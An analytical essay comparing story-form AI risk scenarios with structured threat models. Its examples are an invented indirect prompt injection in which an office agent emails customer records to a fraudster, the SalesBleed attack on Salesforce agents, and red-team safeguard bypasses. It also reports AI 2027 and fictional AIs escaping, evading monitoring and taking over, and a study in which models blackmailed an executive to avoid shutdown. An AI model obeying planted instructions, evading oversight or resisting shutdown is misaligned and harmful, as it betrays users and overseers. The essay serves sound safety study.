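# Practitioner-written scenarios and academic threat models in AI risk: how they differ and which details each gets right

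## Two ways of describing how AI could cause harm

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence systems will cause harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. Writing about it takes two main forms. A practitioner scenario is a concrete story of how events could unfold, written by someone who builds, tests or closely follows AI systems. A threat model is a structured statement of who or what could cause harm, with what goals, knowledge and access, and by which steps.

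Practitioner scenarios take several forms. A forecasting vignette is a short future history, usually with dates, that the author offers as a guess at how things could go. AI 2027, a month-by-month account of AI development that a group of forecasters published in 2025, is similar but longer. A red-team narrative is an account of how testers, acting as attackers, made a system fail. In scenario planning, planners write several different futures and test their plans against all of them, without having to believe any one.

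### One case, told twice

The difference is easiest to see in a single case. An AI agent is a language model with tools, such as a browser or a mailbox, that carries out tasks on its own. The model receives both its user's request and the web pages it opens as text, so it can wrongly treat a sentence on a page as an instruction. Security researchers call the deliberate use of this weakness indirect prompt injection. Here is an invented example as a practitioner might write it.

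> Ruth Pell works for Hadley Catering Supplies, a sixty-person company on an industrial estate outside Leeds. On Tuesday, March 9, 2027, she has an eleven o'clock call with a firm that wants to sell Hadley ovens. At twenty to eleven, she asks her office agent to find out what other buyers think of them. The agent can use her email, a web browser and the customer database. Colin Wray, who looks after IT, gave all the sales agents the same access in January because working out who needed what would have taken him a week. The agent opens a page of reviews. One of them, posted in February by a self-described chef, ends with a paragraph telling AI assistants to email the current customer list to a given address for verification before reporting back. The agent exports 4,200 records, emails them, and writes Ruth a fair summary of the reviews. She reads it and takes her call. Nine days later, a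 café owner rings to ask why Hadley has sent her a second invoice with new bank details. Wray finds the agent's email in the sent folder that afternoon. He removes every agent's access to the database, and on Friday he reports the breach to the regulator.

And here is the same case as a threat model.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Actor | A fraudster outside the company |
| Goal | Get customer records, to make false invoices convincing |
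| Knowledge | Knows that office agents read review pages and that some can reach customer data. Does not know which company's agent will come, or on what task |
| Access | Can post text on a public page. Cannot log in to the company's systems, change the agent's standing instructions or see its reasoning |
| Steps | Post the instructions; an agent reads them during ordinary work; the agent exports records; the agent sends them out; the fraudster uses them |
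| Harm | Loss of private data; fraud against customers |

The table leaves out Ruth, the ovens, the date and Wray's lost week. Omitting the lost week is unfortunate because it explains why the agent could reach the database at all. But the table does state what the chef could not do, which a reader of the story has to guess and someone designing a defense needs to know.

Researchers define these limits carefully. In *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a set of standard tests for these attacks, the attacker is an ordinary participant, such as a vendor or a buyer, who can place content only where that role normally could. The attacker cannot change the user's instructions, intercept the agent's tool calls or read other people's data. *AgentSecBench* (2026) has a similar attacker and defines a successful attack exactly, as one in which the model reveals a protected marker string, prints a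 particular token or picks a forbidden action. It also states that the AI need not be malicious. Hadley's agent isn't malicious, and acts as if it is being thorough.

Threat models have no agreed set of fields. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, sorts attacks on AI by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes indirect prompt injection by position (external), knowledge (none of the system's insides), goal (to compromise integrity, so that the system stops doing what it should) and persistence. A change in one field can change which defenses work. The attacker in *Beyond Instruction Override* wants to influence a decision that the user's task already involves, such as which supplier to pick, whereas Hadley's fraudster wants the agent to do something Ruth never asked for. A filter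 for out-of-place actions might stop the fraudster but miss the manipulated choice of supplier.

An attacker who doesn't know the user's task can't make sure that the agent ever reaches the planted text. *Beyond Instruction Override* therefore pairs each attack with a task that leads the agent to that text, and measures the attack's effect under that pairing. A company can learn from the result what happens once its agent has read the page, but neither the story nor the table covers how often an agent will read such a page.

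### What can happen, how likely it is, and how bad it would be

The usual way of keeping these matters apart is older than the AI literature. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, argued that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does. One answer to all three is a triplet ⟨s, p, x⟩: a scenario, its probability and a measure of the damage. The risk is the full set of such triplets,

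R = {⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩}, i = 1, 2, …, N.

In *The Words of Risk Analysis*, Kaplan (1997) later filled in one row as an illustration. The scenario was a fire or explosion, the likelihood was 0.01 percent, and the consequences were $100,000, two injuries, some environmental problems and embarrassment. He also recommended starting with a row zero, the scenario in which everything goes to plan. For Hadley, row zero would be an agent that reads the reviews, reports on the ovens and sends nothing to anybody. Writing this row first is useful because every accident can then be described as a departure from it at a particular point.

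People often define risk as probability times consequence. Kaplan and Garrick thought this misleading and preferred "probability and consequence". A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 million and a certain loss of $1,000 have the same product, but few firms would treat them alike. Kaplan and Garrick also addressed a criticism of the Reactor Safety Study, a well-known analysis of nuclear accidents. Critics had objected that any list of scenarios is finite while the real list is infinite, and that the dangerous scenario may be one nobody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick agreed and added a row N + 1, "other", with its own probability, so the analyst has to estimate how likely the missing scenarios are.

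The Hadley story answers the first of the three questions, what can go wrong, very well. It partly answers the third, what the consequences would be, with 4,200 records and one false invoice. It does not answer the second, how likely the event is. A reader cannot tell whether such a theft will strike one firm in ten next year or one in a million, and the realism of the café owner's phone call does not help. In a footnote, Kaplan and Garrick call a scenario with a consequence but no probability a hazard. Their example is the ocean, which is a hazard to anyone, though the risk is great in a rowboat and small aboard the *Queen Elizabeth*.

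The threat model in the table has no probabilities either, which is normal. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement of how security specialists work, lists four questions: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what to do about it and whether the job was good enough. None of them is about likelihood, which is reasonable for people who can fix the weakness. Wray can remove the agents' access to the database without knowing the odds. A regulator choosing between ten dangers, or a company deciding whether to release a model, needs probabilities more.

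### Threat models and risk models

A risk model is a causal path from a hazard to a harm, with estimates of likelihood and severity, and is meant to answer all three questions. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) splits the work into scenario building, which lays out the causal steps, and risk estimation, which assigns likelihood and harm to them. Before any numbers are added, the scenario has to name the initiating hazard, the conditions already in place, the events in causal order, the points where a safeguard may hold or fail, and the final harm. The Hadley story includes most of these but mentions no safeguards, so a modeler would have to ask whether the company had none or the writer left them out.

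A risk model also doesn't need a threat actor. *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* (Corvin, September 2026) reported that AI coding agents had put more than 13,000 images into public code repositories, exposing customer records and unreleased features. The customers' loss resembles the one at Hadley, but no one fits the role of threat actor, and there is no goal to describe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) avoids the phrase "threat modeling" because that term implies a threat actor, and some AI risks have no clear one.

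*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) notes that writers on AI often use "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably. Touzet and colleagues treat threat modeling as the branch of risk modeling that usually involves an adversary, and add that some sources, including an earlier NIST document, include threats without one. Kaplan recalled a similar problem in risk analysis. The Society for Risk Analysis, when it was new, set up a committee to define "risk". After four years of work, the committee recommended that each author define it for himself.

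European regulation treats scenarios and threat models as stages of one process. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out how developers of the most capable general-purpose models can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. A company that signs it first writes scenarios for each large-scale risk, then models the pathways to harm, then estimates probability and severity. The estimates can be loose, such as "unlikely" and "high impact", or a percentage range and a sum in euros. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes a six-step method intended to be more precise. It begins by specifying an actor, a target, a type of attack and a unit of harm, which for cyberattacks is US dollars.

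According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), many developers mostly set thresholds for what a model can do and use capability as a proxy for risk. This leaves out who would want to use the model for harm and what defenses they would meet. Many developers also report only marginal risk, which is the difference from a baseline, the level of risk or harm expected without the AI system. For a thief using a chatbot, this difference is called uplift, meaning how much AI raises a person's speed or chance of success at a task over the baseline. But companies choose their own comparisons, and some use their previous model or a competitor's. If every new model is only slightly riskier than the last, the total risk can rise substantially without any single report showing it.

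### Kinds of detail

Scenarios and threat models both consist of separate claims, some of which can be right while others are wrong. Most of their content falls into eight kinds of detail.

| Kind of detail | Example from the Hadley case |
|---|---|
| Mechanism | The agent treats text on a web page as an instruction |
| Order of events | The company grants broad access before anyone plants the review |
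| Date | The theft happens on March 9, 2027 |
| Size | The agent sends 4,200 records |
| Actor | An outside fraudster is behind it |
| Access | The fraudster can post a review but cannot log in |
| Institutional response | Wray cuts the agents off and tells the regulator |
| Harm | Customers receive false invoices |

*Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes SalesBleed, an attack that researchers at the security firm Zenity Labs developed against AI agents in Salesforce, a widely used system for customer records. The attacker, who needs no password, fills in a public sales form on a website and hides instructions in the entry. When an agent later processes the record, it follows the instructions, looks up other customers' details and sends them out, without the victim clicking on anything.

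The Hadley story's accuracy varies by detail. It is close to SalesBleed on mechanism and access, but it is wrong, or at least crude, about how the data gets out. SalesBleed hides the data in lookups of internet addresses instead of using email, and those lookups slipped past a Salesforce safeguard on outgoing links. The institutional response differs more. Zenity told Salesforce in June 2026, Salesforce finished the fix on August 18, and Zenity published in September. Researchers found the hole, and the SalesBleed account doesn't include the harm in the last row of the table. The similarities don't count as successful prediction, since anyone inventing an office-agent story in late 2026 can copy from cases like SalesBleed.

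Some kinds of detail can be scored with existing measures. The pace multiplier scores the timing of AI progress by dividing the speed of real progress by the speed a scenario depicted, so 0.75 means three quarters as fast. The Brier score measures the error in a probability by squaring its difference from what happened, so lower is better. A forecaster who gives an event 80 percent scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Actors are harder to score because writers often describe them vaguely. "A fraudster", for example, could be a teenager or a well-funded team of professionals. The *Code of Practice* shows how specific a description can be. Its "non-state external threats" are roughly as capable as ten experienced security professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, already have major attack infrastructure, and start with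 no access to the target.

### Who writes, and in what form

Descriptions of how AI could cause harm can be sorted by who wrote them, practitioners who work hands-on with AI systems or academics, and by whether they are scenarios, which tell a story, or threat models. Discussions of this subject tend to conflate these two distinctions. Practitioners write many of the scenarios and academics write many of the threat models, but each group writes both.

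SalesBleed is a story by practitioners that follows an attacker's actions in sequence, but practitioners also write models. Meta's safety framework for its most advanced AI pairs each catastrophic outcome with a numbered threat scenario, such as the complete takeover of a computer network that has all its security updates installed, and distinguishes high-skill from low-skill actors. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the framework at length and calls for more on the causal pathways. Among academics, Chin, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, maps six catastrophic risks step by step from hazard to event to consequence. Academics sometimes write fiction too. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, opened his book *Life 3.0* (2017) with a tale about a small team that secretly builds a very capable AI, uses it to earn money online and ends up in control of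 the world.

| | Story | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-on worker | Zenity's SalesBleed attack, as Poireault tells it | Meta's threat scenarios, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* |
| Academic | Tegmark's tale in *Life 3.0* | The risk pathways in Chin |

The grid's categories are approximate. Kaplan and Garrick, whose definition of risk academics now cite as a foundation, both worked for private firms. Work in the right-hand column isn't always quantitative either, since Chin deliberately maps pathways without quantifying them. In Kaplan and Garrick's 1981 terms, those pathways are hazards, as is the story of Ruth Pell.

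Most of the evidence on which approach to trust compares formats rather than authors, largely for practical reasons. An experimenter can write up the same events as a story and as a bare list, give each version to a random half of the readers, and compare their judgments, but can't randomly assign people to ten years of security testing. In real documents, the effects of format and author are hard to separate because the person who knows the system best may also be the one who chose to tell a story about it. Zenity's researchers would have found the same flaw if they had reported it as a table of fields, so a result that counts against stories is weak evidence against the people who write them.

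## The case for writing risk as a story

The story of Ruth Pell covers nine days at one company, while the best-known stories about AI risk cover years and involve governments. The people who write those stories defend the form mainly as a way of finding things out. Deciding what happens next makes a writer face questions that someone listing abstract dangers can avoid. A story also gives critics something specific to criticize.

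### One year at a time

The clearest account of the method comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, whose *What 2026 looks like* (2021) is an imagined history of AI from 2022 to 2026. He was then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a nonprofit that lists the essay among its research. OpenAI hired him about a year later, according to the blogger Scott Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025). Kokotajlo didn't build AI for a living in 2021, so he was a practitioner only in the sense that he followed it closely.

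He started from the present and wrote the most plausible history of 2022 that he could. He treated that history as settled and wrote 2023 as a continuation of it, then 2024, and so on. Whenever he had to invent something, he asked what would really happen. Sometimes he found what he had written implausible but moved on because he couldn't think of anything better. He expected the real world to diverge quickly from the story, and he invited anyone who later held this against him to produce their own equally detailed story from 2021.

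The essay's treatment of AI agents shows how one year's developments lead to the next. Kokotajlo reconstructed his reasoning in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Developers who have a model that predicts text well can train it to write text well, which gives them a chatbot. They can then train the chatbot to write notes to itself before answering, which is now known as chain of thought. After that, they can have several models pass work to one another and check it, which Kokotajlo called a bureaucracy and developers now call an agent framework. This kind of reasoning gives a mechanism and an order of events but not dates, and Kokotajlo said he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

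The last part of the method comes after publication. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo later founded, describes it in a footnote. The writer waits, then checks whether events are roughly on track or heading somewhere else. If they are on track, the writer estimates how fast they are moving compared with the story and speeds up or slows down the rest of the forecast to match. For example, if a scenario puts an event 24 months after publication and events are moving at 0.75 times the story's pace, the new estimate is 24 ÷ 0.75 = 32 months after publication.

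This adjustment changes only the dates, not the mechanism, the order of events or the actors. It applies only if the writer has already judged that the story gets the direction of events right. There is no formula for that judgment, and the person making it usually wrote the story.

Kokotajlo also answered the suspicion that a story can prove anything. He argued that most authors work backwards from an ending they have already chosen, whereas real events run forward and aren't arranged to make a point. Writing events in order, without choosing the ending first, removes one source of bias, but a writer's expectations still affect which next step looks plausible. In a later note on the essay, Kokotajlo said that when he wrote it, his median date for advanced AI was around 2029, and that his unfinished chapter on 2027 had AI taking over. The trends he relied on already implied something like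 this, and the story added detail, or "flesh on those bones".

### What the writers say they gain

The best example of an unexpected question is the 2021 essay's passage on what Kokotajlo called chatbot class consciousness, after the Marxist term for workers' awareness of their shared position. By 2026 in the story, hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots, and they ask about the chatbots' feelings millions of times a day. Inconsistent answers embarrass companies, so they train the chatbots to describe themselves consistently. But users find flat denials of any feelings boring, so the chatbots end up describing what is painful and pleasant for them and complaining that the system is unjust. Excerpts go viral, and more users ask. Some companies compromise by making the chatbot first say that the subject is speculative and offer links to the science.

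Kokotajlo told Collier that nobody had been asking this question in 2021, and that he thought of it only because the story had reached that point. This is plausible, since each step in the passage depends on the one before. Without mass use there would be no daily questions, and companies would have no reason to care about the answers. But this is one writer's memory of his own thinking, and nobody tested whether another forecaster would have come up with the same question by listing questions instead of writing a story. Kokotajlo has since said that he probably put too much weight on market forces.

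Writers also hope to find flaws in a scenario by writing it out. A possibility that sounds sensible in summary may prove implausible in detail, and one that sounds absurd may turn out to consist of reasonable steps. But writers miss the problems they don't look for. In the 2021 story, people play video games with their AI assistants, because developers already knew how to train AI on games. Kokotajlo later realized that processing a game's images would be very expensive and bring in little extra revenue. He told Collier that he should have done more "napkin math" on the business side. A modeler who had to estimate the cost might have caught this sooner.

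Kokotajlo and his colleagues most often cite better arguments as the benefit of writing stories. Researchers had long debated whether AI would have a "fast takeoff" or a "slow takeoff", meaning a quick or gradual rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Two people can argue about this without realizing that they mean the same thing by different words. If each tells a story, they can find the month in which their stories diverge. Kokotajlo admired the short accounts of AI catastrophe by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, but wanted more detail because they gave no dates, durations or numbers. He also quoted another researcher, Buck Shlegeris, who wanted someone to write a trajectory that included world GDP for every year.

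Specific claims attract specific corrections. Kokotajlo wrote that most Americans got their news from sites such as Twitter and Reddit. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, pointed out that many people over forty used television, radio and print, and he added her objection to the text. Other exchanges were less useful. In his later note, Kokotajlo said the story might have reached Dyson swarms, vast numbers of solar collectors around the sun, by about 2028. Commenters then argued about how quickly machines could take Mercury apart for materials and whether a published design for doing so broke the second law of thermodynamics. Kokotajlo had asked one of them for disagreements about what would happen by 2026, and got very few.

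In the same note, Kokotajlo suspected that many readers who expected advanced AI to be more than twenty years away had found the story about right without noticing what it implied. He argued that anyone living through those events would have strong evidence that something drastic was close. If he was right, readers can agree with each year of a story without facing its conclusion, which partly undercuts the claim that concreteness brings disagreements into the open. These readers would have disagreed with Kokotajlo by decades without learning it from the story, and he had to spell out the implication in abstract terms to make the point.

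### A workshop for short futures

Kokotajlo wrote his essay for a workshop that was part of AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021), which collected forecasting vignettes about AI and its effects on society. Participants wrote a draft, asked others how realistic it was, revised it, and repeated this until the complaints about realism died down. AI Impacts ran two small workshops. Participants didn't need literary talent or realistic views to begin with, and they could come just to criticize other people's drafts.

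One purpose of the project was to check that abstract beliefs about AI, hopeful ones as well as predictions of extinction, had at least one plausible concrete version. Someone who thinks competition between companies will keep AI safe should be able to describe a few years in which it does. Failing to write such a story doesn't prove the belief wrong, but repeated failure by several people who hold it would be a bad sign.

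The organizers also hoped that a large collection would reduce bias by covering more possible futures, but they acknowledged that they had no systematic way of choosing which ones to write. If fifteen of twenty vignettes are about takeover, that shows what the writers find interesting or worrying and can't be used to estimate takeover's probability. The stopping rule also has a weakness, since complaints about realism may die down because everyone in the room shares the same assumptions rather than because the story has become realistic.

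### AI 2027

Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that published its first major work, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. He had done governance research on scenario planning at OpenAI, according to the nonprofit's *About Us* page. His co-author Eli Lifland, also at the nonprofit, had worked on an AI research assistant and ranked first on a forecasting leaderboard run by the research organization RAND. Thomas Larsen, a third full-time author, had founded an AI safety advocacy group. Romeo Dean was finishing a master's degree in computer science at Harvard. Alexander volunteered to rewrite the text in a livelier style. None of the five was working for a company that builds leading AI models when the scenario appeared.

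The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that builds AI mainly to speed up AI research. By early 2026 its models let the company improve its algorithms 50 percent faster, meaning it makes as much progress in a week as it would in a week and a half without them. In 2027 China steals the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, of OpenBrain's best system. AI then automates coding and the rest of AI research, and by the end of the year it exceeds the best humans at every cognitive task. Staff find signs that the system is sabotaging work meant to keep it under control. Somebody leaks a memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down.

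From there, the story splits into two endings. In one, the company keeps racing, people hand more and more decisions to AIs that don't share their goals, and in 2030 the AIs kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the company pauses for a few months, switches to a safer design and keeps control, although it can't be sure of that at the time.

*AI 2027* was written one period at a time until it reached an ending, then discarded and written again from the start. It also draws on comments from more than 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play governments and companies and respond to one another's moves. The race ending was written first. In episode 50 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2026), Lifland said he and his coauthors added the second ending partly because a single one might make them look more confident than they were.

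The writers also wanted a version of the second ending in which the world slowed AI development for much longer than two or three months, in case making AI safe turned out to be hard. They tried but couldn't write one that seemed realistic, because of the politics between countries. A list of recommendations could have included "slow down for several years" without exposing that problem. How much the failure shows depends on how well the writers understood what governments would do, and other writers might have succeeded.

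Lifland also pointed out that always choosing the most plausible next step can make a story unusually calm. Suppose each month has a 3 percent chance of an extraordinary event. The most likely outcome in any one month is that nothing extraordinary happens, so a writer who always picks it will describe two quiet years. But the chance of at least one such event in 24 months is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52 percent. The authors tried to correct for this by feel, and Lifland thinks they probably should have included more strange events, even though critics would have singled out each one.

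The details in the finished story therefore reflect very different levels of confidence. For the main points, such as whether the AI would share human goals and how far governments would get involved, the authors tried to write what they thought most likely. For others they forced themselves to pick one outcome. They had the AIs come to want, as ends in themselves, things that are useful for almost any goal, an outcome Lifland recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent. They kept the figures for computing power in line with their research because those were easy to update. They kept 2027 as the date for the rapid rise in AI ability, although by publication Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 and some of the other authors expected it later still. It was still his single most likely year, and Alexander admitted that changing it would have been annoying.

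A reader can't see any of this in the narrative. The writers tried to compensate with a panel of figures beside the text, long footnotes and separate research papers on subjects such as computing power and AI goals. They also say that their forecast is much better grounded through 2026 than afterward, because the earlier part mostly extends existing trends. These additions help careful readers a lot, and together they supply much of what a risk model would contain.

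Lifland said openly that the story was also meant to reach people, because a scenario feels more pressing than an abstract argument and is easier to read to the end. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Reaching people is a reasonable aim for those who think the danger is real, but it is in tension with Kokotajlo's remark that reality isn't trying to entertain anyone. Alexander's rewriting made the text more engaging without making it more likely to be true.

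### AI 2040: Plan A

AI Futures Project used the same form for a different purpose in its next large scenario, *AI 2040*, released in July 2026 with the subtitle *Plan A*. The scenario recommends what governments should do. It starts from a world in which AI far beyond human ability would otherwise arrive in 2030, and the American and Chinese governments agree to delay it until 2040. A discussion page, the *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, lists six authors: Larsen, Dean, Brendan Halstead, Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Kokotajlo. Greenblatt was chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Alexander contributed less this time and chose not to be listed.

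In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander explains that the scenario assumes America makes only good decisions, while every other country follows its own interests and cheats when cheating benefits it. This makes it possible to examine whether a good policy would work despite such rivals, but not whether an American government would adopt it.

The treatment of computer chips shows how writing a plan as a story puts its questions in order. The two countries agree to move their AI chips into data centers that each can inspect, which raises the question of how many chips a cheating government could hide. Inspectors could trace an estimated 98.5 percent. The next question is how long a government would need to build something dangerous with the other 1.5 percent, and the estimate is somewhat more than a decade. This gives the whole plan a deadline, since an agreement that takes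 fifty years to achieve anything would leave a cheating government plenty of time. Each estimate comes from a supplement and is open to challenge.

In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, AI Futures Project explains why it writes scenarios. It proposes testing any plan for dealing with advanced AI by whether its supporters can write a plausible story in which the plan makes the world better. While drafting its own story, the group had America and China agree to pause before AI could outperform the best human programmers. The group realized that neither country could check whether the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology didn't exist. It then added a crash program earlier in the story to develop that technology, and also changed its actual policy priorities.

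They apply the same test to other people's proposals. Many strategies aim to beat China to human-level AI, and the essay quotes the writer Gwern Branwen asking what the winner is supposed to do next. If the lead lasts a year, does the American government sabotage its rival, offer it a license or simply enjoy the economic growth? They also test legal liability, which would make AI companies pay for harm they cause. They argue that in the world of AI 2027, a company two months ahead of a Chinese competitor and unsure whether its own system is safe wouldn't change course because of a lawsuit that might come later.

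The test's result depends heavily on which story the tester picks. Liability looks useless in a race that ends with AI in control, but much more useful in a world where the main danger is ordinary criminals misusing chatbots. The test's proponents concede this and reply that people should argue openly about which world is more likely. They also say the test is best suited to grand plans, and that passing it isn't enough to make a policy good. They compare it to requiring a blueprint from a construction firm, which exposes bad bids but doesn't guarantee that the building will stand.

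The essay also describes the drawbacks of stories. A story doesn't show which of its parts the author is sure of, and debates can get stuck on minor details. Busy officials may not have time to read it. Writing it can make the author more confident while leaving the confusing parts unexamined, and a future can start to seem more probable just because someone has imagined it in detail. The essay's remedy for this last danger is to write several scenarios with different starting points.

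One commenter on the announcement of Plan A asked why the American government never takes over the AI companies in the plan, given how unpopular the companies are and how much legal power the government has. This is a good objection, and it is much easier to make against a plan that includes dates and presidents than against a call for international cooperation.

### Fiction, and an old objection to it

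Vignette writers claim to be guessing what will happen. Two well-known pieces of fiction claim only that something like this could happen.

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous independent writer who follows AI research closely, published *It Looks Like You're Trying to Take Over the World* in 2022. In the story, a researcher at a technology company starts a routine experiment in which software searches for better ways to train neural networks. One of the resulting models is far more capable than anyone expected. Its training data includes web text about an imaginary AI that turns the world into paperclips. The model considers that it might be that AI, works out that the rewards would be enormous if so, and begins to act accordingly. It breaks out of the company's computers, copies itself across the internet, and eventually destroys humanity.

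Branwen wanted to help readers picture a sudden takeover that relied only on kinds of neural networks and effects of scale that researchers already knew about. He filled the story with links to real papers, some on meta-learning, in which a model gets better at picking up new tasks while it is being used, and others on how larger models trained on more data gain abilities that smaller models lack. The story therefore gives more support for its mechanisms than most fiction does, and readers can follow a link to check whether a particular effect is real.

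The links support the parts of the plot individually, though, and the plot depends on how they combine. A single training run has to turn a useful model into one that can outwit the world before anyone looks at it. A stray idea from a web page has to become a stable goal that survives copying. The escaping model has to break into one system after another without failing badly enough to attract a competent investigator. Branwen shows what each of these steps would look like but doesn't argue that they are likely, and no paper he links to could establish that they would all happen in a single week.

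Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a similar story in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe, and Soares was its president. Their AI, Sable, belongs to a fictional company called Galvanic. It has a long-term memory, becomes more capable when it runs on more chips, and reasons in strings of numbers instead of English. Galvanic runs it overnight on 200,000 chips to work on hard mathematics problems. Sable spends some of that time thinking about its own situation and works out how to keep later training from changing what it wants. It gets a copy of itself out of the company, acquires money and human helpers, and later releases an engineered virus that causes cancer. The survivors come to depend on AI for treatment, which gives Sable more computing power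 and control, and eventually everyone dies.

How Sable reasons is the book's most useful technical detail, and a safety team could draw a practical lesson from that passage alone. Developers can monitor a model that reasons in readable text, at least to some extent, but in 2024 researchers at Meta had already published a method that let a model do part of its reasoning in numbers instead of text. The plot also requires that Galvanic's monitoring miss the crucial night and that a system not yet vastly smarter than humans run a secret operation for months without anyone tracing it back.

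Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the particular route doesn't matter. Someone playing chess against a far stronger program can be confident of losing without being able to predict a single move. They say that events won't follow their story, and they spend the earlier chapters arguing that training gives AI goals its makers didn't intend. Lifland says much the same about the biological weapon in AI 2027. Once misaligned AIs are running everything, he considers the outcome overdetermined, and he and his coauthors just had to pick a method. If that argument holds, objections to the virus or the weapon don't affect the conclusion. But then the story doesn't support the conclusion either, and a skeptic should examine the chess comparison instead. It may not hold, because chess has fixed rules, both players see the whole board, and the weaker player can't switch off the computer.

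The best objection to stories like Sable's comes from Yudkowsky himself. In a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, he complained that people discussing AI kept bringing up *The Matrix* and *Terminator* as though the films recorded real events. He argued that an author chooses events because they make a good story, so a reader who treats them as examples is learning from an invented sample. Even a reader who knows the events are invented may start from the film and adjust too little.

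He also pointed out that probabilities don't fit in fiction, and illustrated this with a mock adventure scene in which the hero carries a titanium sword with 30 percent probability and a crowbar with 20 percent. Eighteen years later, the AI Futures Project had the same problem and made almost the same joke, about a scenario in which the United States takes over AI development "with 38% probability".

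Branwen offers his story as an aid to imagination, and Yudkowsky and Soares place theirs after the argument it is meant to illustrate, so they can all say that they aren't asking anyone to generalize from fiction. That defense is fair, but a reader may still remember the cancer virus long after forgetting the chapter on training. Kokotajlo, who wrote his scenario forward in time, answers the objection about dramatic endings better than either story does, because he at least tried not to choose events for effect. He still had to choose one specific version of events.

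### Red-team narratives

People who test AI systems for a living have real events to describe. Blake Bullwinkel, Amanda Minnich and colleagues, most of them on Microsoft's AI red team, published *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* in 2025. It contains eight lessons and five short case studies, and much of it concerns things a researcher studying a model on its own probably wouldn't see.

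In one case the team tested an application that processed videos and found a weakness in an outdated piece of ordinary video software, not in the AI model. An attacker could have used it to reach the provider's internal network. A team that had tested only the model would have passed the product. The risk at Hadley also depends on more than the model, which follows instructions on web pages but does limited damage until Colin Wray connects it to the customer database.

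Microsoft's testers also found that simple methods usually work. Academic papers on attacking neural networks often assume an attacker who can see inside the model and calculate exactly how to change an input. The testers argued that real attackers seldom do this. In one test, they got past an image-reading model's safeguards by putting the request in the picture instead of the accompanying message. A threat model that assumes an expert attacker with full access may lead a company to spend its budget on the wrong defense.

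Some of the cases had no attacker. The team examined how a chatbot answered a user in distress, and how an image generator depicted bosses and secretaries when the request didn't mention anyone's sex. A product can harm ordinary people who use it as intended, and testers who talk to a system for hours notice this more easily than someone who starts by identifying an attacker.

These cases are strong evidence about mechanism and access, because somebody actually did what each one describes. But nobody can work out from five cases how many products have similar faults, because the team chose where to look and reported what it found instructive. Besides telling the story, the testers record each finding under headings for the system, the actor, the techniques, the weakness and the impact, which are close to the fields in the table for the Hadley attack. The actor can be an ordinary user who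 means no harm.

Other red-team narratives are staged. *Agentic Misalignment*, a June 2025 Anthropic study by Aengus Lynch, Benjamin Wright and colleagues, tested 16 models from several developers in invented workplaces. In the best-known scenario, the model manages a company's email and has a goal of advancing American industry. It learns from the messages that an executive plans to shut it down that afternoon and is having an affair. Nobody tells it to act on either fact. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96 percent of trials, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 percent.

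A few weeks later, Christopher Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist who was also at the UK's AI Security Institute, and his colleagues criticized this type of research in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. Researchers then were fond of their animals and recorded striking anecdotes, and some concluded that chimpanzees could form sentences. Others later reviewed the recordings and found that many of the signs followed cues from the trainers. Summerfield and his colleagues thought that studies of scheming AI likewise gave too much weight to vivid episodes, used too few control conditions, and too readily described a model's output in terms of wants and plans. They also thought the scenarios were contrived, as when an experimenter gives a model a threat, a secret and an email account, which together strongly suggest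 blackmail.

Lynch and colleagues anticipated part of this. They wrote that they had deliberately closed off the model's other options, and that they knew of no such behavior in real use. They also acknowledged that a model trained on human writing might use the affair simply because it was there, citing Chekhov's gun, the rule that a gun on the wall in the first act must go off later. They defended the test by arguing that safety testers should look for failures before they occur naturally. One example is enough for this purpose, just as Zenity's researchers needed only one working attack to show that Salesforce's agents had a security flaw.

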